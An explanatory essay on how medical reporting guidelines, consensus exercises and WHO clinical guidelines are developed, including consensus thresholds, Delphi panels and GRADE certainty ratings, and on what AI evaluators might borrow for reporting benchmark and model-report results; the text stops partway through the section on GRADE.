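# How scientific consensus statements are written, and what AI evaluation can borrow from them

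## Three kinds of consensus document, and why AI evaluators are looking at them

A consensus statement is a document that records what a group of experts or organizations has agreed on through a stated procedure. Medicine produces many of them. *The Rise of Consensus* searched Medline, a large index of medical literature, in June 2026 and found 15,505 publications from the previous five years that matched terms for consensus methods. The search was broad, so the figure indicates scale more than it counts statements. Some of these documents give advice on treating patients, and others list the facts that researchers must include in a published paper. People who test artificial intelligence systems have recently begun to write similar documents for their own field, and some name medicine as the precedent.

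Medicine has at least three kinds of consensus document, with overlapping names but quite different purposes. What AI evaluators can borrow depends on which kind they have in mind.

### Reporting guidelines, clinical guidelines and expert opinion

A reporting guideline is a list of what a study report must contain. The best-known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials, where chance decides which treatment each patient gets. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items. Authors must state, for example, how they chose the number of patients, who generated the random sequence, and how many patients they lost during the trial and why. The EQUATOR Network, an international initiative that promotes reporting guidelines, restricts the term in *What is a reporting guideline?* to checklists, flow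 diagrams or structured texts whose developers used an explicit method and explained it, which excludes an editor's page of tips.

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations on patient care, such as which drug to give, when to offer a scan or when to delay an operation. *Proposed New Definitions of Practice Guidelines for Health and Health Care* (Morizane, Kawai and Kojimahara, 2025) quotes the definition that the US Institute of Medicine adopted in 2011, which requires that systematic reviews inform the recommendations and that the panel assess the benefits and harms of the alternatives. In a systematic review, reviewers search for all the studies on a question and synthesize them, using a method they fixed in advance.

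Cochrane, an international network of health researchers, produces systematic reviews, though people often credit it with writing clinical guidelines. A Cochrane review might establish how much a drug lowers the risk of stroke and how certain that estimate is. The decision to recommend the drug also depends on side effects, cost and what patients want, and Cochrane leaves that decision to others. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence makes many such decisions; elsewhere, specialist societies do. The US National Institutes of Health's archived page on its *Consensus Development Program* lists Cochrane among the organizations that provide evidence reviews. Separating the evidence review from the recommendation matters for AI, where the same team often runs the test, interprets the result and decides what to do about it.

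When a panel has to recommend something but the studies are too few, too weak or too inconsistent to support a guideline, it can issue an expert consensus statement, which rests mainly on its members' opinions. *ACVIM‐Endorsed Statements*, the American College of Veterinary Internal Medicine's 2023 account of the documents it endorses, is unusually blunt, saying that a consensus statement works by "substituting expert opinion for objective fact."

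A single publication can contain both kinds of advice. The 2025 *European Stroke Organisation (ESO) guideline on visual impairment in stroke* uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations, where the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, and "we suggest" for weak ones. Where the working group found too little evidence for either but thought that doctors still needed practical help, its members voted on expert consensus statements, and they warned readers not to mistake these for evidence-based recommendations. Without these labels, readers could not tell a well-tested treatment from one supported only by a vote.

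People usually ask a panel because the evidence is thin, but there are other reasons. According to the NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*, the agency held its conferences when a strong body of evidence existed but had not yet changed what most doctors did. The panel's job was then closer to persuasion, since it gave practitioners an authoritative reading of findings they had been slow to adopt. Panels also settle questions that no study could answer alone, such as which research to fund first.

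The vocabulary is confusing partly because "consensus" describes how a group worked, not what it produced. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for consensus exercises, lists clinical guidelines, reporting guidelines, disease classifications and research priorities among the products of consensus methods. CONSORT, as a reporting guideline, is therefore a consensus statement in the broad sense. But expert opinion carries a different weight in each product. A unanimous panel can be wrong about whether a drug prevents strokes, because that is a fact about the drug. It makes more sense to ask readers what they need to know to judge a trial, since the answer depends partly on them. I would not overstate this difference, because the CONSORT group also gathered empirical studies to support its items.

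### Reporting and conduct

CONSORT has an item on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The item requires authors to report who was blinded and how, but it does not require them to blind anyone. A team that blinded no one can satisfy it by saying so, and readers can then discount the results as they see fit. Hopewell and colleagues open with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done." They state that CONSORT contains no recommendations for designing, conducting or analysing trials, and that nobody should use it to score a trial's quality.

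So a bad study can have an excellent report. The hope is that the list still improves research indirectly. Researchers who know they will have to describe how they generated their random sequence may generate it more carefully, and critics can more easily find and count weaknesses that appear in print. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, express the same hope for consensus exercises. Their checklist does not prescribe a method, but it may alert organizers to biases they would otherwise neglect. It is plausible that checklists improve research in this way, but that claim needs its own evidence, separate from any evidence that they make reports more complete.

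### How groups reach agreement

Three procedures recur in the medical literature, often in combination.

In the Delphi method, panellists anonymously rate a list of proposals over several rounds. Between rounds, they see how the group answered and may revise their ratings. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) gives the method's basic features as unattributed opinions, controlled feedback and a statistical score for the group's view. Medical panels commonly use a modified Delphi, in which the organizers draw the opening list from a literature review instead of asking the panel to come up with it.

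In the nominal group technique, a small group meets in person or online. Members write down ideas in silence, present them one at a time in turn, discuss them for clarity, and then vote on or rank them. Everyone knows who proposed each idea, so the technique relies on silent writing and turn-taking to keep one speaker from dominating. Logullo and colleagues relay advice to limit these groups to nine people.

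A consensus conference works more like a hearing. The organizers have the evidence synthesized beforehand, and specialists present it to a balanced, neutral panel of professionals and community members. The panel, rather than the specialists, then writes the recommendations.

These procedures came into medicine in stages. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed Delphi in the 1950s and 1960s at RAND, an American research organization. The NIH held its first consensus conference in 1977 and produced more than 160 statements before it retired the program in 2013, by which time, it noted, many other bodies were reviewing evidence. CONSORT appeared in 1996, after two earlier groups had proposed reporting standards for trials, and was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. In 2024, Gattrell and colleagues published ACCORD, the first reporting guideline to cover every kind of consensus method,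 because articles about consensus exercises often left out how the organizers chose the panel or what they counted as agreement.

### AI evaluations and model reports

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. The model is the trained network, and the system also includes the software, tools and safeguards around it. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes automated evaluations, in which software scores each answer without direct human judgement. The scorer is often itself a language model, so readers may have questions about the scorer as well as the model being tested.

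Other evaluations are much more like medical research. In a human uplift study, investigators measure how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. They often assign people to the two groups at random, as in many clinical trials.

Developers evaluate their own models, and third-party evaluators (organizations outside the developer), government agencies and independent researchers evaluate them too. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* points out that these groups disclose information differently because their positions and interests differ.

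Developers publish their results mainly in model reports, also called system cards or model cards, which come out with new models. Companies use these reports to support claims about how dangerous a model is, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Governments and outside researchers read the reports to decide how much caution a model calls for, and a poor report can lead them to use too much caution or too little. Model reports look like scientific papers, but staff usually write them on a tight commercial schedule, and McCaslin and colleagues found that they frequently omit basic details of method.

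A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 72% on 200 questions about laboratory virology, and that human specialists average 70%. If the testers ran the benchmark ten times and reported the best run, and the average was only 66%, the model's average is below the specialists'. If the model reached 72% only with a long prompt that included worked examples, and gets 60% with a plain question, then whether it beats the specialists depends on whether the reader cares about a determined expert user or a casual one. If the testers used a version that refuses hazardous questions, and counted each refusal as a wrong answer, 72% could badly understate what the model knows.

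Any of these choices can be legitimate. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a network of ten governments' institutes and offices agreed that an evaluator might reasonably test either best-case performance or performance in expected use, depending on the purpose. But a result is hard to interpret if the reader cannot tell which one it represents. STREAM therefore lists the exact model version, the elicitation (the prompts, tools and other techniques used to draw out a model's abilities) and the number of runs among the details to report. Like CONSORT, it covers the quality of the report, not of the test.

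Something similar to the invented case has happened with question formats. For its 2025 report on the o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, with open-ended ones. McCaslin and colleagues accept that this can make the test more valuable. It also means that scores on OpenAI's version and the original come from two different tests with nearly the same name.

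### Why medicine, and what might not carry over

Medicine already has reporting guidelines for AI, including CONSORT-AI for clinical trials of AI tools and STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reviews these and several others. None fits the ordinary case in which someone publishes a claim about what a general-purpose model can do, so the paper proposes a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for that purpose. Others have borrowed medicine's consensus procedure as well as its guideline format. The systematic review in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) supplies material for a Delphi exercise on evaluation standards, much as a literature review does for a modified Delphi in medicine. In June 2026, a group called Evals-Consensus issued guidance after a public consultation and a Delphi process, as the AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported.

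It is easier to copy the medical procedure than to work out which of its features made it effective and whether the conditions for them exist in AI. Anonymous voting may have improved the panels' judgement, or it may have mattered less than the evidence reviews that the panels read first. CONSORT may owe its standing to careful drafting, or to the journals that endorsed it. Journal editors can send a manuscript back, but a developer can post a model report on its own website without an editor's approval.

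Medicine could also revise its guidelines slowly. Fifteen years passed between the last two versions of CONSORT, but AI developers replace their models far more often, and the methods for testing them change too. AI evaluators also have more reason to withhold details, because a complete trial report is rarely dangerous, while a full account of how testers drew hazardous biological knowledge out of a model could help someone do the same. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the model report. The government network still lists what evaluators should share and withhold as an open question.

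## How a reporting checklist is drafted, step by step

Moher, Schulz and colleagues (2010), four researchers who had helped to develop more than ten reporting guidelines, listed 18 steps for developing one in *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines*. The steps run from establishing that the guideline is needed to translating and updating it. Hopewell and colleagues followed the list for CONSORT 2025, and Gattrell and colleagues followed it for ACCORD. Ng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)*, applied it outside medicine to bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations.

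A written procedure is good evidence of what experienced organizers recommend, but much weaker evidence that their recommendations work. Moher and colleagues say there is no single correct approach, and they argue from experience without comparing checklists drafted in different ways. CONSORT 2025 is not an independent test of their procedure either, because two of the four people who wrote the procedure, David Moher and Kenneth Schulz, also helped run that update.

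Seven of the steps and sub-steps are marked as core. They are preparing for a face-to-face meeting, presenting the evidence there, discussing the reason for each item, deciding who will write what, drafting the statement, dealing with criticism, and encouraging journals to endorse the result. The literature review and the anonymous Delphi survey are not among them, although all three of the later groups did both. An organizer who copies the survey but leaves out the meeting therefore skips core steps in favor of an optional one.

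### Need, money and a list of candidates

The organizers, whom Moher and colleagues call the executive group, first check whether a suitable guideline already exists. If it does, they can extend it instead of writing a new one. The CONSORT extension for surgery, psychotherapy and other treatments without drugs kept all 22 items of the checklist current at the time and added detail to 11 of them. CONSORT 2025 updated the main checklist. Its executive group met in January 2020 with the group behind SPIRIT, a sister guideline for trial protocols (the plans researchers write before a trial starts), and the two groups merged to revise both checklists together.

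Next the developers need money. Moher and colleagues knew of no published figures on cost, so they gave their own: at least 10,000 Canadian dollars for the preparatory work, about 75,000 to bring 20 to 30 people to a meeting, and at least 35,000 for a small writing group to meet several times, or about 120,000 in total at 2010 prices. They knew of no funder with a specific remit to pay for such work. Of 30 guideline developers who answered a survey, 47% had received money from non-profit agencies, 17% from drug companies and 6% from governments. The CONSORT update had a British public research grant. Hopewell and colleagues report that the funder reviewed the study's design but had no part in analysing the data or writing the report. ACCORD had no direct funding, but its organizers' employers, some of them drug companies, let them work on it in paid time.

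Drafters review the literature for earlier guidance, studies of how well authors report this kind of research, and evidence of what can bias its results. Evidence of bias can lead directly to a checklist item. For example, CONSORT 2010 added an item on changes to outcomes after a trial begins because researchers had found that trial authors often left out analyses of outcomes they had promised in their protocols.

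For CONSORT 2025, the executive group started from the 2010 checklist and looked for reasons to change it. It ran a scoping review, a broad search that maps what people have written on a subject, to find published criticisms and suggestions. It also built a database of studies on bias in randomised trials, asked lead authors from several CONSORT extensions for recommendations, and noted ideas received by personal communication. The scoping review yielded 83 suggestions and the other sources 85. The group used these to draft 33 proposed changes, 28 to CONSORT and five to SPIRIT.

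All of that sorting happened before any panellist voted, which gives the organizers a good deal of influence. The CONSORT panel rated proposed changes, so items from the 2010 checklist that nobody had proposed to alter apparently carried over without a new vote. In ACCORD, the steering committee (the project's organizers) first voted on 56 candidate items from a systematic review, then sent the panel 41 of them and a list of what it had excluded. Panellists can counter the organizers' influence by proposing items of their own, but they added little to CONSORT and GLOBAL. Comments in the first round added two proposals to the CONSORT and SPIRIT survey and one to GLOBAL's 32, while ACCORD's list gained seven.

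### The survey, the meeting and the last word

The CONSORT organizers invited 463 people to the Delphi survey. They recruited participants through existing collaborations, professional networks and societies, and a sign-up form on the project's website. The first round had 317 respondents, the second 303 and the third 290, a low rate of loss for a voluntary survey. Panellists rated each proposal from 1 to 5 and left 3,580 written comments.

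*SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), which reports the other half of the same survey, defines a high level of agreement as at least 80% of respondents giving a 4 or 5, or at least 80% giving a 1 or 2. By then the list had 35 proposals, and the panel reached the 80% mark on 14 of them, all for CONSORT. It is slightly unclear what the ratings meant, because Chan and colleagues say panellists rated how important a change was, while Hopewell and colleagues say they rated how far they agreed with including it. These ratings could differ, since a statistician could easily think a detail important and still not want to make every author report it.

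The results then went to a two-day Zoom meeting in March 2023, with 30 invited participants from the same kinds of background as the survey panel. Hopewell and colleagues do not say outright who chose the 30, but it was almost certainly the executive group, which led the project according to the University of Oxford's *SPIRIT–CONSORT Update Project* page. Moher and colleagues write that CONSORT's executive usually starts by inviting a few people it would not hold the meeting without and setting a date with them. It then invites the rest, with a reserve list in case some decline. Moher and colleagues advise against inviting many more than 30 people, because larger meetings are less spontaneous and people interact less.

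Participants at the meeting could overrule the survey. They backed 11 of the 14 changes that had passed the 80% mark, declined the other three, and backed four of the 21 that had fallen short. When discussion showed a split, the organizers ran an anonymous poll, but the polls were advisory and had no set threshold.

After the meeting, the executive group spent two days in Oxford in April 2023 and agreed on the format and wording of each new or modified item. It then sent the draft to the 30 participants, asked whether it reflected what they had agreed, and revised it again after their replies.

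A reasonable case for this arrangement is that survey respondents answer alone and perhaps quickly, whereas people at a meeting hear the evidence and one another's objections. Experiments would have to show whether such discussion improves judgement. The arrangement also lets 30 selected people undo what nearly 300 agreed on, and it lets the executive, which probably selected those 30, settle the text. The 30 have one real check on the executive, which is that they are all authors of the published statement. Moher and colleagues want the whole group to sign off on a guideline before anyone submits it to a journal.

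The group added seven items, revised three and deleted one, for a total of 30. Trial authors must now report, among other things, where readers can find the data, what conflicts of interest the authors have, how they assessed harms, and how patients or the public took part in the research. The deleted item, on how far a trial's findings apply elsewhere, is now part of the item on limitations. These changes don't account exactly for the difference between the old total and 30, because some of the new "items" are lettered parts of a numbered one, and the group also merged in material from the extensions.

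Very few items on a checklist like this rest on direct evidence that doing or reporting a step poorly distorts results. Moher and colleagues would like such evidence for every item, but they say there are few cases where it exists. Their example is allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next. An empirical study supported that item in the first CONSORT. More often, participants agree that readers need a piece of information, and perhaps have evidence that authors often leave it out. AI evaluators who lack studies linking, say, undisclosed prompts to misleading scores are in much the same position as most of CONSORT's authors were.

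### Writing, explaining and publishing

Moher and colleagues advise meeting participants to debate what information an item should cover and leave the wording for later. A small writing group, mostly from the executive, then turns the discussion into "crisply and unambiguously worded" items and a statement of about 2,000 words. Moher and colleagues also suggest trying out the checklist. For QUOROM, the forerunner of the PRISMA guideline for systematic reviews, two organizers gave the draft to students who were writing their own reviews and revised it in response to their comments.

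GLOBAL's trial run came too late for the organizers to accept some of the testers' suggestions. Ng and colleagues asked 12 people to apply the near-final checklist to real manuscripts, six as authors and six as reviewers. Most found the items clear, but the testers also suggested rewording some items and cutting repetition. The organizers rejected most of these suggestions, some because they had too little support and others because they would have changed or removed an item, which the organizers considered impossible once the Delphi process had approved it. A group that wants to learn from users would do better to run the pilot before the final vote.

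The explanatory paper is much longer than the checklist, at perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 words. For each item, it gives a published example of good reporting, the reason for including the item, and any evidence that authors omit the information or that results are biased when the step is done poorly. Moher and colleagues think that a bare list can look dogmatic, and that editors and authors will not follow unexplained demands. They advise groups to hold back the checklist until the explanation is ready. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) was published alongside the CONSORT checklist. The CONSORT group also made a condensed version, which keeps the key points for each item and drops the examples and references.

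Developers often publish the same guideline in several journals at once, because a guideline in one journal may never reach readers of another. CONSORT 2025 appeared simultaneously in *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *Nature Medicine* and *PLOS Medicine*, according to *new consort 2025 statement has announced an expanded checklist* (2025), a notice from EURETINA, a society of retina specialists. Moher and colleagues call dealing with several journals exhausting. They recommend asking the journals to share one set of peer reviewers and letting a single journal do the copy-editing, so that the versions stay the same. They also recommend that developers keep the copyright, which journals had not resisted.

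After publication, the developers ask journals to endorse the guideline. Moher and colleagues distinguish endorsement from adherence, and they want a journal that endorses a guideline to state exactly what it expects, for instance that authors submit a completed checklist with the manuscript. They also recommend measuring whether the guideline has any effect, which few groups had done by 2010.

The process takes years. The CONSORT executive decided on the update in January 2020 and published it in April 2025, two years after the writing meeting. ACCORD took almost three years from when its founders first approached a professional society. Ng and colleagues registered their protocol in January 2023 and published in 2026. Moher and colleagues advise against frequent small revisions, such as annual ones, and prefer occasional large ones with clear version numbers. That advice suits trials, whose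 basic design changes little, better than it would suit AI evaluation.

### What counts as agreement

A consensus threshold is the share or pattern of ratings at which an item counts as agreed. Many organizers have not stated one. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 reported assessing consensus, but only 72 defined it. Without a definition, readers could not tell whether "the panel agreed" meant nearly everyone or a bare majority.

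Groups that state a threshold often choose 80%, with little justification. Ng and colleagues cite Diamond and colleagues as observing that the literature commonly uses 75%, and say they went higher "to solidify our findings." They don't argue that 80% separates good items from bad ones, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

The same 80% threshold can also work differently from one project to the next. In GLOBAL's first round, 145 people rated 32 items on a nine-point scale, and the 24 items that reached 80% were accepted without another vote. The organizers had planned further online rounds but held a one-day meeting in Berlin instead, to allow detailed discussion. The meeting covered the remaining eight items and a newly proposed one, and participants split one of these in two, making ten. The organizers had invited 32 people, and 16 came. With 16 people voting, each vote was worth more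 than six percentage points, and an item needed 13 votes to pass. Five items passed, at least 80% voted against three, and the last two were dropped by default because there was no consensus either way. The organizers later merged two overlapping items, which left 28.

ACCORD's rule was stricter about how long agreement had to last. At least 80% of respondents, with a minimum of 20 respondents, had to choose "agree" or "strongly agree" for an item, and that agreement had to hold over at least two rounds. Neutral answers counted in the total, so they had the same effect as disagreement. Of 133 people invited, 72 agreed to take part, and 58, 54 and 51 completed the first, second and third rounds.

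One ACCORD item, on reporting patient and public involvement, shows how much these details matter. Its support went from 87.5% in the first round to 73.1% in the second and 76.0% in the third. It would have gone straight into the checklist after round one under GLOBAL's rule, and would have passed the final vote with a 75% cut-off, but it failed under ACCORD's own rule. Panellists' comments suggested that some thought it essential only for certain topics, while others disliked the terminology. The steering committee then restored it by 11 votes to none, reasoning that patients' involvement was becoming standard in some kinds of consensus exercise, such as setting research priorities. The organizers could therefore override the threshold that bound the panel, though they published the votes and their reasons.

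A single percentage also doesn't show which groups agreed. Of the 317 people in the first CONSORT round, 198 were statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists, and 17 were patient representatives. If all 17 had rejected a proposal and everyone else had supported it, it would have passed with about 95% support.

An organizer who worries about this can count votes by group. In an invented example, ten academics, ten third-party evaluators, ten government testers and ten developers vote on two items for a checklist on AI evaluation. One possible rule requires 80% of all votes. Another requires at least half of the votes in every group.

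| Invented votes in favour | Academics | Third-party evaluators | Government testers | Developers | All 40 | 80% of all votes | At least half of every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 30 (75%) | Fails | Passes |
| Item B | 10 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 32 (80%) | Passes | Fails |

Item A has some support in every group, and every developer likes it. Item B has the support of almost everyone except the developers, who would have to comply with it. The two rules give opposite results for each item, so an organizer who chose the rule after seeing the votes could decide which item goes on the checklist. This is the best reason to fix a threshold in advance, whatever the number.

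Neither rule is obviously fairer. Under the 80% rule, three groups can impose a demand on a fourth that mostly rejects it. If the fourth group can ignore the checklist, as developers can when it is voluntary, passing the item may achieve little. Under the group rule, six developers can block an item that the other 34 people, 85% of the panel, support. The group rule can also pass an item that half the panel opposes, if it gets exactly five votes in each group. Organizers could require both a high overall share and a minimum in each group, but the checklist would be shorter. They would still have to decide what the groups are and whether ten academics should count as much as ten developers.

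### When the question is not yes or no

Percentage rules suit a panel that must include or exclude an item better than one that must make an estimate. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi in late 2025 with 272 experts, who assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They rated the severity of each risk from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and once assuming that they take pragmatic precautions. They also rated which sectors and people were most vulnerable and who was responsible for acting. In each round they gave reasons for their ratings. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the data or the analysis.

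No answer on that scale means "include," so an organizer looking for agreement has to measure how close the ratings are to each other. One way is to count the ratings within one point of the median, which is the middle rating when all are in order. In another invented example, three of ten experts rate a risk 3, four rate it 4 and three rate it 5. The median is 4 and every rating is within one point of it, so by this measure the panel agrees completely. But under a rule that required 80% of the ratings to be 4 or 5, the panel would not have reached consensus, because only seven of the ten were.

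The median rule can be too generous on a short scale. If the median on a five-point scale is 3, then ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all count as agreement. Experts who spread their ratings evenly across the scale would show 60% agreement without sharing a view. A rule like this needs to require a high percentage of agreement, and readers need to see the full spread of ratings.

Close agreement among experts does not make up for an unclear question. The rubric that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts defined catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses or, for harms that are hard to count, outcomes such as global democratic collapse. They acknowledge that these may not be equivalent, and that experts may have pictured different routes to the same rating. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems themselves, but none of the rubric's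 ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system. Experts found it difficult to fit this risk to the rubric, and several said that their ratings reflected doubt about the framing. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main severity chart. They also describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies, which is the right way to read a Delphi estimate however closely the panel agrees.

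### What ACCORD makes authors disclose

Readers can weigh choices like these only if authors report them, and often they haven't. Before drafting ACCORD, its organizers reviewed 18 studies of how well researchers report consensus exercises. The same omissions recurred, and the 35-item checklist addresses each one.

| What authors often left out | What ACCORD makes them state |
|---|---|
| How organizers chose the panel and the steering committee | Who directed the exercise and what expertise they had, the criteria for panellists, who selected them and how the invitations went out |
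| Panellists' backgrounds | Relevant characteristics of those who took part in each step |
| A definition of consensus | The definition, the reason for it, and whether agreed items went to another vote |
| Response rates | The number of panellists and the response rate at each step |
| Anonymity | Whether organizers planned it, whom it covered and how they guaranteed it |
| Feedback between rounds | How panellists received it, and whether it included figures or comments |

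Twenty-one of the 35 items concern methods. Several of these cover the organizers' power, which the omissions in the table can easily hide. Authors must say whether the steering committee took part in the panel's decisions, and they must list every item changed or removed and explain when and why. They must also report departures from the protocol, any incentives for panellists, the funder's role, and conflicts of interest among organizers and panellists, and how the organizers managed those conflicts.

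Like CONSORT, ACCORD covers only how a study is reported. A group could define consensus as 51% agreement, choose friends as panellists and overrule them at the end, and still comply fully if it reported all of this.

Under ACCORD, authors should report who was responsible for selecting panellists. In the CONSORT 2025 statement, Hopewell and colleagues say only that the 30 panellists were "invited," though they refer readers to a separate paper for a fuller account of the methods, and ACCORD appeared after the CONSORT group had held its meetings. Ng and colleagues, who used ACCORD to report their own study, disclose much more. They list three departures from their protocol, including the loss of a planned survey round, and acknowledge that holding the meeting in Berlin restricted who could come.

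The rating scale that Ng and colleagues report for the GLOBAL checklist contradicts their rule for including items. The scale runs from "essential" at 1–3 to "non-essential" at 7–9, but an item qualified for the checklist if 80% of raters put it at 7–9. Taken literally, GLOBAL would consist of items that bibliometricians rated non-essential. One of the two descriptions is presumably a mistake, and readers can check which, because Ng and colleagues posted the survey form and the aggregate votes online.

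## How guideline panels turn reviewed evidence into recommendations

A panel recommending a drug can rely less on its members' opinions than a group writing a reporting checklist can. Organizations that write clinical guidelines therefore have a review team collect and assess the studies first, and the panel reads the results before making its recommendation.

The World Health Organization (WHO) handbook for guideline developers sets out how panels should turn reviewed evidence into recommendations. Its second edition, WHO (2014), was still in use in 2025, when WHO's *Guidelines Review Committee* page listed an update as under development. WHO's *Corticosteroids for COVID-19* (2020) followed the handbook and is a convenient example because it dealt with a single class of drugs and WHO published the panel's vote. The panel considered whether doctors should give COVID-19 patients corticosteroids,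 a group of cheap anti-inflammatory drugs that includes dexamethasone.

### Who reviews and who decides

A steering group of WHO staff plans the guideline and chooses the other participants. It commissions a review team, usually from outside WHO, to find, assess and combine the studies. It also picks the panel, usually 10 to 20 people from outside WHO. Panel members include specialists, health workers who will use the guideline and people whose treatment it will affect. They are unpaid, take part as individuals and declare their interests before WHO appoints them. Only the panel decides what to recommend. External reviewers check the draft for errors and unclear wording but cannot change a recommendation, though the panel should meet again if the reviewers have major concerns. The Guidelines Review Committee must then approve the document.

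The corticosteroid panel had 23 voting members. Two were patients who had survived COVID-19, and their votes counted the same as everyone else's. Four methodologists advised the panel without voting, and 15 observers from WHO and its partner organization did not take part in the discussion.

Gopinathan and Hoffman (2018) trace this division of labour to criticism of WHO's earlier guidelines. WHO responded by giving separate groups specified roles and, in 2007, creating the review committee. The separation makes it harder for an expert who favours a treatment to choose the studies that support it. But the separation is incomplete, because the panel helps frame the questions and ranks the outcomes before the review begins. The steering group also selects both the panel and the review team, and it may draft recommendations before the panel meets. The organizers of a guideline can therefore influence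 the result much as the executive group of a checklist can.

### From a question to a pooled result

A question like "Do corticosteroids work for COVID-19?" is too vague to review, so WHO has its guideline developers divide each question into four parts, known as PICO: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. In this case, the population was people with COVID-19 at different levels of severity, the intervention was corticosteroids by mouth or injection, and the comparison was care without them. The outcomes included death within 28 days, the need for a mechanical ventilator and side effects. Changing any part can change the answer, since a drug might shorten illness without saving lives, or save lives only among the sickest patients.

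The review team next writes a protocol, which sets out which studies it will accept, where it will search and how it will analyse the results. Publishing the protocol in advance lets readers see whether the team changed its rules after seeing the studies' results. The team that pooled the corticosteroid trials registered its protocol on PROSPERO, a public register of systematic reviews. WHO had recruited the investigators of seven trials for a prospective meta-analysis, in which researchers agree to combine trials before knowing their results. This one was only partly prospective, because the largest trial, RECOVERY in Britain, had already announced its findings.

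Reviewers then search databases and trial registers, discard studies that fail the protocol's criteria, and extract data from the rest. Usually at least two people screen the studies independently, so that one person's mistake or preference does not decide which are included. Following the protocol can mean leaving out a relevant study. A trial called MetCOVID was registered after the corticosteroid team had searched the registers, so the team reported it in a supplement and noted that including it would have changed little.

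Reviewers assess each study they keep for risk of bias, meaning the chance that a flaw in its design or conduct distorted the result. They ask, for instance, whether doctors could predict which treatment the next patient would get, whether patients knew what they were taking, and whether the researchers lost track of many participants. This step depends on reporting guidelines such as CONSORT, because reviewers can't judge a precaution that was left out of the trial report.

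Finally, the team synthesizes the results, using meta-analysis if the studies are similar enough. A meta-analysis takes a weighted average of the studies' estimates. A common method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so an estimate with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight.

The WHO panel received results from eight randomised trials with 7,184 patients. One of the eight did not report deaths by severity, which left these figures:

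| Patients | Evidence on deaths | Relative risk of death (95% confidence interval) | Difference per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 7 trials, 1,703 patients | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.91) | 87 fewer deaths |
| Severe | 1 trial, 3,883 patients | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | 67 fewer deaths |
| Non-severe | 1 trial, 1,535 patients | 1.22 (0.93 to 1.61) | 39 more deaths |

A relative risk of 0.80 means that the treated group had four-fifths of the risk of the untreated group. To calculate the number of deaths prevented, the reviewers also needed the untreated risk. Their figure of 67 fewer deaths implies that about 335 of every 1,000 severe patients died without corticosteroids, since one-fifth of 335 is 67. In a hospital where only 100 of every 1,000 would die without them, the same relative risk would mean 20 fewer deaths. For this reason, the panel told readers that they might prefer to use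 local death rates, but it valued even a small reduction in deaths so highly that it applied its recommendation everywhere.

The most important choice in the review was to split patients by severity. In the RECOVERY trial as a whole, 22.9% of patients given dexamethasone died, compared with 25.7% of those not given it. A panel that looked only at those totals could have recommended the drug for every hospital patient, including those with the mildest illness, whom it may harm. Subgroup results are often unreliable, because a trial divided in enough ways will show some differences by chance, so the panel checked this one against published criteria for credible subgroup effects before deciding to make separate recommendations for severe and non-severe illness. It used an oxygen saturation of 90% to separate the two groups and admitted that this cut-off was arbitrary.

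### How GRADE rates certainty

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating the certainty of evidence and the strength of a recommendation. It has four levels of certainty. At high certainty, reviewers are confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, it is probably close but could be substantially different. At low certainty, it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty it probably is. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, so the same trials can give moderate certainty about deaths and low certainty about side effects.

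Under the method WHO uses, evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatment, starts with a low one. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons.

| Reason to lower the rating | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The studies had flaws that could have distorted their results |
| Inconsistency | The studies disagree, and nothing obvious explains why |
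| Indirectness | The patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question |
| Imprecision | The studies are too small to narrow down the effect |
| Publication bias | Researchers have probably left unfavourable results unpublished |

Panels can raise the rating of observational evidence for three reasons: the effect is very large, it grows with the dose, or the likely distortions would all make it look smaller than it is.

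The estimate for non-severe COVID-19 came from a randomised trial, so its rating started at high. Reviewers reduced it to low because the trial was not blinded and the estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer deaths to 61% more.

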